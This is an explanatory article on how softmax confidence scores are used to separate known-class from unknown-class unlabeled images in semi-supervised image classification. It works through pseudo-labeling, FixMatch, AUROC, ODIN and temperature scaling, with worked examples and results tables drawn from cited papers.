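# Using softmax confidence to separate known-class from unknown-class unlabeled images in semi-supervised learning

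## What goes wrong when unlabeled images come from unknown classes, and what is a softmax score?

An image classifier assigns each image to one class from a fixed list, such as cat, dog or horse. Supervised training requires many hand-labeled images, and labels are expensive, especially when only a specialist such as a radiologist can provide them. Semi-supervised learning (SSL) reduces the number of labels needed by training the network on a small labeled set together with a large unlabeled one. The unlabeled images are often cheap to collect and contain information about the boundaries between classes.

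Most SSL methods assume that every unlabeled image belongs to one of the labeled classes. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) gives an example where this assumption fails. Someone who wants to classify ten people's faces has only a few photographs of each person, so they add a large collection of photographs of random people. Hardly any of the added images will show one of the ten. An unlabeled image is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to a labeled class and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it doesn't. Some papers call an OOD image an outlier or a distractor. When the unlabeled set contains classes that the labeled set lacks, the two sets have a class mismatch.

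The survey *Semi-supervised Deep Learning for Image Classification with Distribution Mismatch* (Calderon-Ramirez, Yang and Elizondo, 2022) also lists other ways labeled and unlabeled sets can differ. The same classes can appear in different proportions or look different, as in scans of different groups of patients, and labels can follow different conventions, as when two doctors put the same x-ray into different classes. These differences often occur alongside unknown classes, but finding the OOD images does not correct them.

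One way to find OOD images with little extra computation is to use the probabilities that the partly trained classifier already gives each unlabeled image, one for every labeled class. The method ranks the images by their largest probability and trains the network only on those near the top. According to *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* (Yuan, Hou and colleagues, 2026), existing methods for class mismatch rely heavily on such scores, even though networks also give high scores to images of unknown classes.

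### From logits to a score

For an image $x$ and $K$ labeled classes, the network outputs $K$ raw numbers $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1, and the softmax score is the largest of these:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}, \qquad s(x) = \max_k p_k$$

Suppose a classifier has the classes cat, dog and horse. Image A has logits (4, 1, 0). Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the probabilities are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, and the score is 0.94. Image B has logits (1.2, 0.9, 0.7). Their exponentials are about 3.32, 2.46 and 2.01, so the probabilities are 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26, and the score is 0.43. The classifier labels both images as cats, but A has a much higher score than B.

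Dividing through by the largest exponential gives a more telling form. If $m$ is the class with the largest logit, then

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq m} e^{-(z_m - z_j)}}$$

The softmax score depends only on the differences between the logits. Logits of (−6, −9, −10) give the same score as (4, 1, 0), 0.94, although all three are negative. Softmax also has no entry for "none of these", so for an image of a truck, the network still divides the whole probability among cat, dog and horse. The score therefore cannot fall below $1/K$, here 0.33.

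The use of this score as a detector goes back to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, where Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) caution against reading it as the probability that a prediction is right. Exponentials grow fast, so a small increase in one logit can change the probabilities a great deal. Their classifier for handwritten digits gave random noise an average score of 91%.

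### Two signals from unlabeled images

A loss is a number that training reduces. SSL methods add a second loss, computed on the unlabeled images, to the ordinary loss on the labeled ones. Most of the methods relevant here use one or both of two signals.

Pseudo-labeling treats the class with the largest probability as the true label if that probability exceeds a threshold, which Oliver and colleagues set at 0.95. The loss is $-\ln p$ for the pseudo-label class, so each training step raises that probability at the expense of the others. This is useful when a dog gets the pseudo-label "dog". But if the network gives a truck 0.96 for "horse", the same step pushes the truck further into the horse class. None of the available labels is correct for the truck, but once it passes the threshold, the loss still trains the network to assign it one. The step also raises the truck's score slightly, so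 it will probably pass again in the next round, and similar trucks will tend to follow. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2020) describe this as error propagation in *Semi-Supervised Learning under Class Distribution Mismatch*. They make the same criticism of entropy minimization, a closely related method that rewards confident predictions on all unlabeled images, without a threshold.

Consistency training shifts an image by a few pixels, flips it or adds noise, and penalizes the network if its output changes. *RealMix* (Nair, Fuentes Alonso and Beltramelli, 2019) explains the idea behind this, that images of one class form a cluster and the boundary between classes should run through the empty space between clusters. Small alterations should then never move an image across that boundary.

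This signal can do harm on OOD images even though it names no class, because the network's output for one copy of an image serves as the target for another. A network that gave every copy of the truck a probability of one third for each class would incur no penalty, but if its output for one copy already leans toward "horse", training spreads that lean to the rest. Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to the general tendency of deep networks to be overconfident, meaning that they assign probabilities higher than the rate at which their predictions are right.

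Many methods also sharpen the target, which itself pushes the network toward higher confidence. Nair and colleagues square each probability (they raise it to the power $1/T$, with $T = 0.5$) and rescale the results to sum to 1. For image B, this turns 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26 into 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19. The network then trains toward 0.52 for "cat", even if image B shows one of the other two animals or none of the three.

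Newer methods join the two signals. In the form that Yuan and colleagues give as the common one, the network first sees a weakly altered copy of each image, with output $p^w$, and then a strongly altered copy, with output $p^s$. The loss for one image is

$$\mathbb{1}\left[\max_k p^w_k > \tau\right] \cdot \left(-\ln p^s_{\hat{y}}\right), \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_k p^w_k$$

The bracket equals 1 if the score of the weak copy exceeds the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}$ is the pseudo-label. FixMatch, a 2020 method that many later ones build on, has this form. So many SSL methods already used a softmax threshold before anyone used one to separate out images from unknown classes.

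### The six-animal test

Oliver and colleagues devised the test that most later work on class mismatch copies. It uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. The classifier has to tell apart the six animal classes (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog and horse) and gets 400 labeled images of each, 2,400 in all. The unlabeled images always come from four classes, and the mismatch proportion is the share of those four that are vehicles rather than animals. At 0% all four are animals, at 50% two are animals and two are vehicles, and at 100% they are airplane, automobile, ship and truck. The test compares the classifier with a supervised baseline, which is the same network trained on the 2,400 labeled images alone.

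All the SSL methods they tried got worse as vehicles replaced animals, and with enough mismatch, using the unlabeled images gave a higher error than the supervised baseline. They called the result surprising, but noted that they had not re-tuned the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and the weight of the unlabeled loss) for the new conditions, and that doing so might narrow the gap.

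Oliver and colleagues published these results as a graph. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with the same code, running six existing methods five times each, and their numbers make the pattern easier to see. The table gives test error in percent, measured when error on a separate validation set was lowest during training. The supervised baseline had an error of 24.0%.

| Method | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
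|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labeling | 22.4 | 24.0 | 25.4 | 26.1 | 26.3 |
| Virtual adversarial training | 20.6 | 23.1 | 23.8 | 25.5 | 26.2 |
| Π-Model | 21.6 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 26.4 | 26.6 |
| Temporal Ensembling | 21.9 | 24.2 | 25.7 | 26.3 | 27.0 |
| Mean Teacher | 21.7 | 24.1 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 26.8 |
| Weight averaging (SWA) | 21.6 | 23.3 | 23.7 | 23.9 | 24.1 |

The methods below pseudo-labeling are all forms of consistency training. The Π-Model compares two random passes of the same image through the network. Temporal Ensembling uses a running average of past outputs as its target, while Mean Teacher uses the output of a copy of the network whose weights are a running average. Virtual adversarial training makes the small change to the image that alters the output most. SWA averages the network's weights during training.

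With no mismatch, every method beats the baseline. With one vehicle class in four, most of them lose this advantage, though the differences from the baseline are then mostly within the variation between runs. At 100% mismatch, five of the six methods are 2.2 to 3.0 points worse than the baseline, and SWA is level with it. Stopping at the best validation error also makes the methods look better. When Chen and colleagues instead took the median error over the last 20 epochs (passes through the data), Mean Teacher had an error of 29.1% under full mismatch and the Π-Model 29.4%, against 23.8% for the baseline.

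They inherited their hyperparameters from the original study, so the caveat about tuning applies to their numbers too. The caveat seems partly justified. Nair and colleagues ran the same test with other training settings, and their supervised baseline, which used no unlabeled images, had 20.3% error. Mean Teacher's error rose from 17.9% without mismatch to 20.6% under full mismatch, barely above that baseline. The error of MixMatch, which combines consistency with sharpened targets and blends of images, still rose from 16.8% to 22.1%. The evidence is thin (two random seeds at most), but it suggests that some of the harm in the original test came from the settings.

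*Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also points out a design problem. Tests of this kind keep the size of the unlabeled set fixed, so each added OOD class replaces an ID class, and the error may rise because ID images were removed. The table partly supports this. Virtual adversarial training lost 5.6 points as the share of OOD classes rose from 0% to 100%, but 3.4 of those were its original lead over the baseline, which it was bound to lose once no ID images remained. Only the other 2.2 points, which put it below the baseline, count as harm.

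He and colleagues therefore held the ID images constant and added growing numbers of OOD images, with five CIFAR-10 classes known and 100 labels. The supervised baseline reached 61.7% accuracy. Pseudo-labeling fell from 67.7% to 65.4% but stayed above the baseline throughout, while FixMatch fell from 61.2% to 36.5%. They conclude that unknown classes do not necessarily do damage, which is true, but 13 of the 15 methods they compared lost accuracy, and six ended below the supervised baseline.

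Of the two explanations that He and colleagues give for why FixMatch suffers so much more than plain pseudo-labeling, the better one seems to be that the loss in pseudo-labeling is tiny. The other is FixMatch's fixed threshold, but pseudo-labeling commonly has one too. If a truck scores 0.96 for "horse", pseudo-labeling on that same view gives a loss of $-\ln 0.96 \approx 0.04$. FixMatch applies the label to a heavily distorted copy, and if the network gives that copy only 0.30 for "horse", the loss is $-\ln 0.30 \approx 1.20$, about thirty times as large. Training on the distorted copy makes FixMatch learn a lot from each pseudo-label, including the wrong ones.

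### Measuring the ranking

If OOD images can do this much damage, it matters how well the softmax score tells them from ID images. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of ID images above it against the share of OOD images above it. The area under it has a simple meaning:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{ID}}) > s(x_{\text{OOD}})\big)$$

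The AUROC is the probability that a random in-distribution (ID) image scores higher than a random out-of-distribution (OOD) image, with ties counting half. Suppose three ID images score 0.94, 0.80 and 0.43, and two OOD images score 0.70 and 0.35. The ID image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.43 against 0.70, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. An uninformative score gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

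Since only the order of the scores matters, a score can be badly overconfident and still rank images well. For example, the digit classifier gave random noise an average score of 91%, but it gave most real digits a higher one, and Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 90%.

AUROC also doesn't depend on how many ID and OOD images there are, which limits its usefulness for SSL. A threshold might accept 80% of ID images and 10% of OOD images. With 1,000 of each, the accepted set contains 800 ID and 100 OOD images, so 89% of it is ID. With 1,000 ID and 9,000 OOD images, it contains 800 ID and 900 OOD images, so more than half of it is OOD, even though the AUROC is the same.

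### Right, known or useful

Discussions of filtering often conflate three questions about an unlabeled image: whether the network's prediction is right, whether the image belongs to a labeled class, and whether training on it would improve the classifier.

The prediction for an OOD image is always wrong because none of the available labels is correct. But the network can also misclassify an ID image, for example by labeling a dog as a cat. A perfect OOD detector would keep that dog image, and pseudo-labeling would then train the network to classify it as a cat. Hendrycks and Gimpel treat detecting errors and detecting OOD images as separate tasks, although they use the same score for both. In their results for a CIFAR-10 classifier, misclassified test images had a mean score of 80% and photographs of scenes from another dataset had a mean score of 72%, so an image with a score in that range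 could be either.

An ID image with a score of 0.99 is a safe choice but not a very useful one, because the loss is already close to zero and the network learns almost nothing from it under plain pseudo-labeling. OOD images, meanwhile, sometimes help. *A Realistic Evaluation of Semi-Supervised Learning for Fine-Grained Classification* found, in experiments with bird and fungus species, that SSL methods could benefit from images of unknown species when the network was trained from scratch, but that such images often did harm when it started from weights learned on another dataset. In one of the tests by He and colleagues, FixMatch rose from 61.2% to 71.0% accuracy when the added OOD images were all trucks, and fell to 50.4% when they were all frogs. The gain from trucks should be read cautiously, because FixMatch had started slightly below the supervised baseline and none of the other 13 methods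 in that test gained from them. Still, both trucks and frogs were OOD, so a filter that removed every OOD image would have discarded both.

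## Why would a classifier be less confident about classes it has never seen?

A softmax filter can remove trucks only if they tend to score lower than animals, and ordinary training does not optimize for this. The loss on the labeled images measures only how well the network tells the known classes apart. If trucks do score lower, that is a side effect of how the network recognizes cats, dogs and horses.

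The earlier layers of an image classifier turn the pixels into a list of numbers called features. The last layer computes a logit for each class by taking a weighted sum of the features and adding a bias, with separate weights for each class. When the network trains on a labeled dog, the loss falls if the dog logit rises above the others, so features that respond to muzzles or floppy ears acquire large positive weights for "dog". If all the known classes are animals, a photograph of a truck shows few of the things that raise any class's logit. Wheels and windshields don't help tell a dog from a cat, so the network may not have learned to respond to them. The truck's logits then tend to stay close together, and because the softmax score depends only on the gaps between logits, the score is low.

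Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, separate two ways in which this can happen. Write $h$ for the vector of features and $w_k$ for the weights of class $k$. Leaving out the bias, the logit is

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h = \|w_k\| \, \|h\| \cos\theta_k$$

The length $\|h\|$ measures how strongly the image activates the features, and $\theta_k$, the angle between $h$ and $w_k$, measures how well the pattern of activation matches class $k$. An unfamiliar image can activate the features weakly, or activate them strongly in a combination that fits no class.

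Suppose there are three classes whose weight vectors have length 1 and are 120° apart. A typical dog image has a feature vector of length 4 that points exactly along the dog weight vector, so its logits are (4, −2, −2) and its softmax confidence is 0.995. If the feature vector points the same way but is half as long, the logits are (2, −1, −1) and the confidence falls to 0.91. The logits and confidence are the same for a feature vector of length 4 that has a cosine of 0.5 with the dog weight vector, if the rest of it is perpendicular to all three weight vectors. If the feature vector is both half as long and misaligned in this way, the logits are (1, −0.5, −0.5) and the confidence is 0.69.

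Pearce and colleagues prove that shortening $h$ lowers the score whatever the weights are. A poorer match lowers it reliably only if the weight vectors are spread out evenly, as in the example. They prove this for two and three classes, and approximately for large numbers of classes. The weight vectors of trained networks are spread out fairly evenly, with similar lengths and nearly equal angles between them, although those for related classes, such as dog breeds, lie closer together.

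To test whether the arrangement matters, they fixed the last layer's weights in several patterns, trained the rest of the network on three classes of handwritten digits, and used pictures of clothing as OOD images. Every version classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly, but only the evenly spread weights and the freely trained ones gave a high AUROC. A classifier can therefore be very accurate on its own classes even when its softmax score is poor at separating unfamiliar images from known ones.

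### Does the effect hold far from the training data?

Pearce and colleagues argue that the toy plots often used to criticize softmax confidence are misleading. These plots show problems with two input numbers, where confidence keeps rising as one moves away from the training points. With only two inputs, there are hardly any features to extract, and the obvious way to get far from the data is to multiply a training point by a large number. In the common type of network they consider, this also multiplies the features, which widens the gaps between the logits and so raises confidence. Images can't get far from the training data this way because pixel values have a maximum, and an image from an unknown class is not a known-class image with its pixel values multiplied.

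As a brute-force check, they also trained a network on digits shrunk to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels and gave it $2^{27}$ (about 134 million) random patterns. The patterns with the highest scores were noisy but contained recognizable parts of digits. At least in this small case, high confidence did require some resemblance to the training images.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) shows that across eight image and text datasets, a network's predictions moved toward a constant default as the inputs became easier to tell from the training data. The later layers of a trained network respond mainly to a narrow set of directions, which the features of training images occupy. The features of an unfamiliar image lie partly outside those directions, so they shrink from layer to layer until the biases, which are the same for every image, dominate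 the output. Kang and colleagues found that these biases together produce roughly the prediction the network would make without seeing any image, which for a classifier is the frequency of each class among the training labels. They also proved, for a simplified type of network, that features outside the narrow set of directions must become small.

If the labeled classes are equally common, the default output is $1/K$ for each class, which gives the lowest possible confidence score. The argument is weaker when the labels are unbalanced. If 80% of the labeled images were cats, an image with no features the network could use would tend toward a score of 0.8.

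A more serious gap is that Kang and colleagues studied unusual versions of known classes, such as noisy photographs and drawings, rather than unknown classes. They also found exceptions, such as images deliberately altered to mislead the network, and say that they cannot yet predict when the effect will occur. Their account makes it plausible that a classifier trained on animals would have low confidence when shown a truck, but they didn't test that.

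### A probability among the known classes only

*Generalized ODIN* (2020) treats the lack of a "none of these" option in softmax as a missing factor. The probability that an image belongs to a known class and that this class is $k$ is

$$P(k, \text{known} \mid x) = P(\text{known} \mid x) \cdot P(k \mid \text{known}, x)$$

Softmax estimates the probability of class $k$ given that the image belongs to some known class, but not the probability that it belongs to a known class at all. An image of a truck might have a 1% chance of belonging to a known class and, if it does, a 96% chance of being a horse. The probability that it is a horse is then less than 1%, but the classifier outputs 96%. Filtering by softmax score works only to the extent that the score happens to be low for images that are unlikely to belong to a known class.

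*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that using confidence to separate known from unknown classes is misconceived, because a network can be unsure how to label an image that certainly belongs to a known class and confident about one that belongs to none. In the paper's example, a classifier for cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane if the airplane happens to share a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs.

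Li and colleagues support both halves of the argument with networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label fits. Although these are ID images, the networks' confidence on them was so low that scores based on the logits separated them from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%. In a broader comparison of 14 networks, they set the threshold so that 95% of ID images passed, and on average more than 60% of the OOD images also passed.

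The ranking can still be useful despite these results, since a filter for SSL can tolerate some mistakes. The results also help predict which images it will misplace. A dog half hidden behind a sofa shows few familiar features and may score low. A dog sitting in front of a truck may score high, whether the photograph is meant to show the dog or the truck. An unknown class that resembles a known one, as wolves resemble dogs, has most of the features the network responds to, so it may also score high. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this problem the "familiarity trap".

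In the worst case, an image from a known class and one from an unknown class produce the same features, so no calculation on the features or logits can separate them. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and found that the features of dogs largely overlapped with those of cats, because training had never required the network to learn what distinguishes the two.

Pearce and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the error comes from such overlap. They trained a network on each of five image datasets in turn, using the other four as OOD images. The softmax score had an average AUROC of 87.7%. Entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over all the classes, reached 88.4%, and a statistical model of where the training images lie in feature space reached 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point gap between entropy and the feature-space model to OOD images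 that land in regions of high confidence and to ambiguous training images. They attribute the remaining 7.4-point shortfall from 100% to overlap.

The split between overlap and other causes is rough, because any flaw in the statistical model also counts as overlap. It also varies a lot. With clothing as the known dataset, overlap accounted for only 1.5 points and the other causes for 9.7. Still, the split suggests that much of the error comes from the features the network has learned, and adjusting the softmax cannot correct that part.

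### The first systematic measurements

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) reported that rejecting images whose softmax probability fell below a threshold helped somewhat with unknown classes, but did not solve the problem of artificial patterns that networks classify with high confidence. A year later, Hendrycks and Gimpel published the paper that made this a standard method. They tested the score across many tasks with a measure that requires no choice of threshold.

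They trained each network normally on a full set of labeled images, either 60,000 handwritten digits from MNIST or 50,000 photographs from CIFAR-10 or the 100-class CIFAR-100. They then gave the trained network test images from the same dataset together with OOD images from other sources, and computed the AUROC of the softmax score. The last column of the table gives the average score of the OOD images. All values are percentages.

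| Known dataset | OOD images | AUROC | Average OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes (SUN) | 95 | 72 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes (SUN) | 91 | 56 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88 | 77 |
| MNIST | Handwritten characters (Omniglot) | 96 | 86 |
| MNIST | Printed characters (notMNIST) | 85 | 92 |
| MNIST | Black-and-white CIFAR-10 photographs | 95 | 87 |
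| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90 | 91 |
| MNIST | Uniform noise | 99 | 83 |

These are good results for a score that takes almost no extra computation, but the conditions were much easier than in SSL. The networks had thousands of labeled images per class (hundreds for CIFAR-100), while SSL has few, as Yu, Ikami and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Task Curriculum Framework for Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning*. Most of the OOD images also came from very different sources. It is easier to tell photographs or static from handwritten digits than to tell trucks from horses in the same photo collection.

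Hendrycks and Gimpel came closest to testing a class mismatch in their text experiments, where they left some topics out of the training data and used them as the unknown classes. The AUROC was 95% and 92% for two collections of news stories, but only 75% when they left out five of 20 internet newsgroups.

The way the score was computed probably inflates the image results too. They describe counting only correctly classified test images as ID, and the base rates they report fit this better than a count of all test images. Misclassified ID images tend to score low, so leaving them out makes the two groups easier to separate. The CIFAR-100 network misclassified about a fifth of its test images, and an SSL classifier early in training may misclassify considerably more.

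As the digit classifier's high scores for noise already showed, the height of the scores is a poor guide to the quality of the ranking. Separation depends on how the OOD images score relative to the ID images on the same network, so a lower OOD average doesn't guarantee better separation. The CIFAR-100 network gave scenes an average of 56% and the CIFAR-10 network gave noise 77%, but the AUROC was higher for the CIFAR-10 network. The effect of a fixed threshold, however, does depend on the values themselves, so the same cutoff can be strict for one network and lax for another.

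### Temperature can change the order

Calibrating overconfident scores means matching them to how often predictions are correct, ideally without changing their ranking. The usual method is temperature scaling, which divides every logit, and therefore every gap between logits, by a temperature $T$ before the softmax. The resulting score for an image $x$ is $s_T(x)$.

Changing the temperature $T$ never changes the predicted class. With two classes, it doesn't change how the images rank by confidence either, because each image has only one gap between its top logit and the other, and a larger gap gives higher confidence at every temperature. With three or more classes, the ranking can change, because confidence combines several gaps whose relative influence depends on $T$.

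For example, image C has logits (2, 0, 0) and image D has logits (3, 1.6, −5). The gaps between the largest logit and the other two are 2 and 2 for C, and 1.4 and 8 for D.

| Temperature | Image C | Image D | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.965 | 0.943 | C |
| 1 | 0.787 | 0.802 | D |
| 10 | 0.379 | 0.431 | D |

At a low temperature, confidence depends almost entirely on the smallest gap, and C's smallest gap is larger. At a high temperature, all the gaps count nearly equally, so D's distant third class raises its confidence relative to C's. Using a temperature of 0.5 is equivalent to the sharpening that Nair and colleagues apply to their targets, so ranking images before sharpening can select different ones than ranking them afterward.

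*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which the confidence ranking of three images is different at each of three temperatures. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) calls this sensitivity "disturbing" because rescaling the logits can make a softmax-based score look better or worse without changing the accuracy.

How often it matters is less clear. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) holds that temperature can improve the order only for a "vanishingly small" set of inputs, those whose scores tie at the new temperature. That seems too strict, because two images also change places if their scores tie at some temperature between the old and new ones, as C and D do between 0.5 and 1. The mild temperatures that people use for calibration may affect few pairs, but a change from 1 to 1,000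 leaves much more room for reordering.

### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) used such large temperatures in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. Their method, ODIN, keeps the trained network and the softmax score but adds a high temperature and a small change to each image. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) stresses that this use of temperature is not calibration. At $T = 1{,}000$ every score lies close to $1/K$, and only the tiny differences between scores carry information.

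The reason for the high temperature becomes visible when one approximates the exponentials. For a gap $g$ that is small compared with $T$, $e^{-g/T} \approx 1 - g/T + g^2/(2T^2)$. Let $U_1$ be the average gap between the largest logit and the others, and $U_2$ the average squared gap. Then

$$s_T(x) \approx \frac{1}{K - \frac{K-1}{T}\left(U_1 - \frac{U_2}{2T}\right)}$$

The score rises with the average gap, $U_1$, and falls with the average squared gap, $U_2$. Liang and colleagues found that in-distribution images usually had a larger $U_1$, which helps the detector. But among images with the same $U_1$, the in-distribution ones tended to have a larger $U_2$, which lowers their scores and makes them harder to separate.

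They explain this by the similarities between known classes. For a photograph of a dog, a CIFAR-10 network gives "cat" a logit not far below "dog" and "truck" a much lower one, so the gaps between the top logit and the others are uneven. For the OOD image they show, the remaining logits were all similar. The dog's resemblance to a cat lowers its ordinary softmax score. A higher temperature shrinks the $U_2$ term until the ranking depends almost entirely on the average gap. In their experiments, the benefit leveled off above a temperature of about 100.

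The other component changes the pixels. ODIN computes the gradient of the log score, which gives the direction in which each pixel would have to change to raise the score, and moves every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in that direction:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ln s_T(x)\big)$$

It then runs the altered image through the network and compares the new score with the threshold. To a first approximation, $\ln s_T$ rises by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Liang and colleagues observed that this sum was usually larger for ID images, even when an ID and an OOD image started with the same score. The same $\varepsilon$ therefore raises the ID image's score more, which separates the two. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the approximation becomes inaccurate and detection gets worse. The step also requires a gradient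 computation and another pass through the network for each image.

The table compares the plain softmax score with ODIN on a DenseNet. CIFAR-80 and CIFAR-20 are a random split of the CIFAR-100 classes into 80 known and 20 unknown. "OOD accepted" is the share of OOD images that pass when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images.

| Known classes | OOD images | AUROC, softmax → ODIN | OOD accepted, softmax → ODIN |
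|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 95.3 → 99.1 | 34.7 → 4.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 70.4 → 90.7 | 82.2 → 44.3 |
| CIFAR-80 | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 76.8 → 91.7 | 84.4 → 46.3 |
| CIFAR-80 | CIFAR-20 | 76.6 → 77.8 | 84.1 → 81.1 |

Liang and colleagues chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ for each OOD dataset using 1,000 of its images. They report that the choice of OOD images for this tuning mattered little, but someone who starts with unsorted, unlabeled images has no known OOD images to tune on.

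The last two rows are the most informative about class mismatch. They use the same known classes, and the plain score does about equally well on both sets of OOD images. ODIN adds 15 points of AUROC when the OOD images come from another dataset, but barely more than one point when they come from unknown classes in the same dataset. Two other networks also gained only 1.2 and 1.3 points on the CIFAR-20 images. So much of ODIN's advantage seems to depend on differences between image collections. The six-animal test has no such differences, because its animals and vehicles all come from CIFAR-10.

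## How is the score turned into a filter during training?

Hendrycks and Gimpel scored images with networks that had finished training. In SSL, the network scores the unlabeled images while it is still training, and the images that pass the filter affect that training. The cutoff therefore has to work even as the scores change, and early filtering mistakes must not harm training too much. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) describes detecting likely OOD images and suppressing their influence as a major trend in work on class mismatch.

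### The training loop

Filters of this kind share the same basic loop:

1. Train the network on the labeled images alone, or give the unlabeled loss very little weight, until the predictions carry some information.
2. Run unlabeled images through the network and compute their softmax scores.
3. Accept the images whose scores pass a threshold.
4. Update the network, using the usual loss on the labeled images and an unlabeled loss on the accepted ones.
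5. Return to step 2 with the updated network.

An image rejected in one round can still pass later, because it gets a new score in the next round. A round can be as short as a single training step. At each step, FixMatch draws 64 labeled and 448 unlabeled images, scores the unlabeled ones and updates the network with those that pass, repeating this about a million times. Scoring adds almost no computation, since the same pass through the network also produces the pseudo-labels.

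Methods differ in what the network learns from an accepted image. FixMatch trains it toward a single class. Chen and colleagues' method, uncertainty-aware self-distillation (UASD), keeps the whole set of probabilities as the target. Its loss for a labeled and an unlabeled image together is

$$L = -\ln p_y(x_{\text{lab}}) + w(t)\, f(x) \left(-\sum_k q_k(x) \ln p_k(x)\right)$$

Here $y$ is the true class of the labeled image, $p$ is the network's current output, and $q$ is an average of its past outputs for the unlabeled image $x$. The filter $f(x)$ equals 1 if the image passes and 0 if it fails, and the weight $w(t)$ grows during training. If $q$ gives an accepted image 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat", the network trains toward those probabilities instead of a one-class label of "dog". This does less harm when the filter wrongly accepts an image from an unknown class, such as a truck.

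*They are Not Completely Useless* (Huang, Tai and colleagues, 2020) proposes TOOR (transferable OOD data recycling), which can apply the unlabeled loss of any existing SSL method to the accepted images. TOOR also sorts the rejected images a second time and brings back those that resemble the known classes.

The first step of the loop matters because an untrained network produces scores that have little to do with the class of an image. Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, raised the weight of the unlabeled loss from zero over the first 80 epochs. They found a slow increase very important, because otherwise the network easily got stuck in a state where it did not classify the images in any meaningful way. Later methods handle the start of training in different ways:

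| Method | Training on labels alone | Weight of the unlabeled loss |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | None | Constant from the first step |
| RealMix | None described | Taken from MixMatch, which raises it during training |
| UASD | None | Rises from 0 to its full value over 200,000 steps |
| TOOR | 5,000 steps | Rises to its full value over 200,000 steps |

UASD takes its schedule from Oliver and colleagues, who trained for 500,000 steps, as TOOR also does. TOOR's weight at step $i$ is

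$$\lambda(i) = \exp\left(-5\left(1 - \min\left(\tfrac{i}{200{,}000},\, 1\right)\right)^2\right)$$

This gives a weight of 0.007 at the start, 0.29 after 100,000 steps and 1 from step 200,000 on. A low weight limits how much early mistakes can change the network, but it doesn't keep any OOD images out.

FixMatch doesn't need a gradual increase because few images reach its threshold early in training. More pass as the network becomes more confident, which Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, describe as a natural curriculum "for free". This only works with a high fixed threshold. RealMix accepts a set share of every batch, so it accepts images from the first step, when their ranking is still close to random. It therefore needs a gradual increase more than FixMatch does, and apparently gets one only through the settings it borrows from MixMatch. Nair and colleagues do add a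 schedule for the labeled images. With 250 labels or fewer, they limit training on labeled images that the network already classifies confidently, to avoid overfitting to them.

### Fixed thresholds

The simplest rule accepts an image if its score $s(x)$ exceeds a constant threshold $\tau$. FixMatch sets $\tau = 0.95$ on most datasets. TOOR applies the rule to a score averaged over time. It uses a threshold of 0.95 for SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, and 0.9 for its other datasets.

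Although the two rules are nearly the same, Huang and colleagues list FixMatch among the traditional methods that cannot handle class mismatch, and they leave it out of their comparison. The rules differ mainly in purpose. Sohn and colleagues use the threshold to discard images whose pseudo-labels are probably wrong, while Huang and colleagues use it to discard images from unknown classes. A truck with a score of 0.6 fails both tests. FixMatch already filters by softmax score, so adding an OOD detector gives it a second filter. Sohn and colleagues tested FixMatch on STL-10, whose unlabeled part contains some OOD images, and reached an error of 5.2%, compared with 19.9% from training on the labeled images alone.

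According to *USE* (2026), filtering by confidence works well when the unlabeled set contains few or no OOD images, but often fails when it contains many. FixMatch's steep loss of accuracy in the tests by He and colleagues fits this. *C-Score* (2026) points out that OOD images with confident predictions can enter training just as ID images do.

Sohn and colleagues tried several thresholds on CIFAR-10 with one set of 250 labeled images. The table gives percentages, and the two middle columns show values from the end of training.

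| Threshold | Unlabeled images accepted | Wrong pseudo-labels among them | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100.0 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| 0.75 | 99.8 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| 0.90 | 99.2 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
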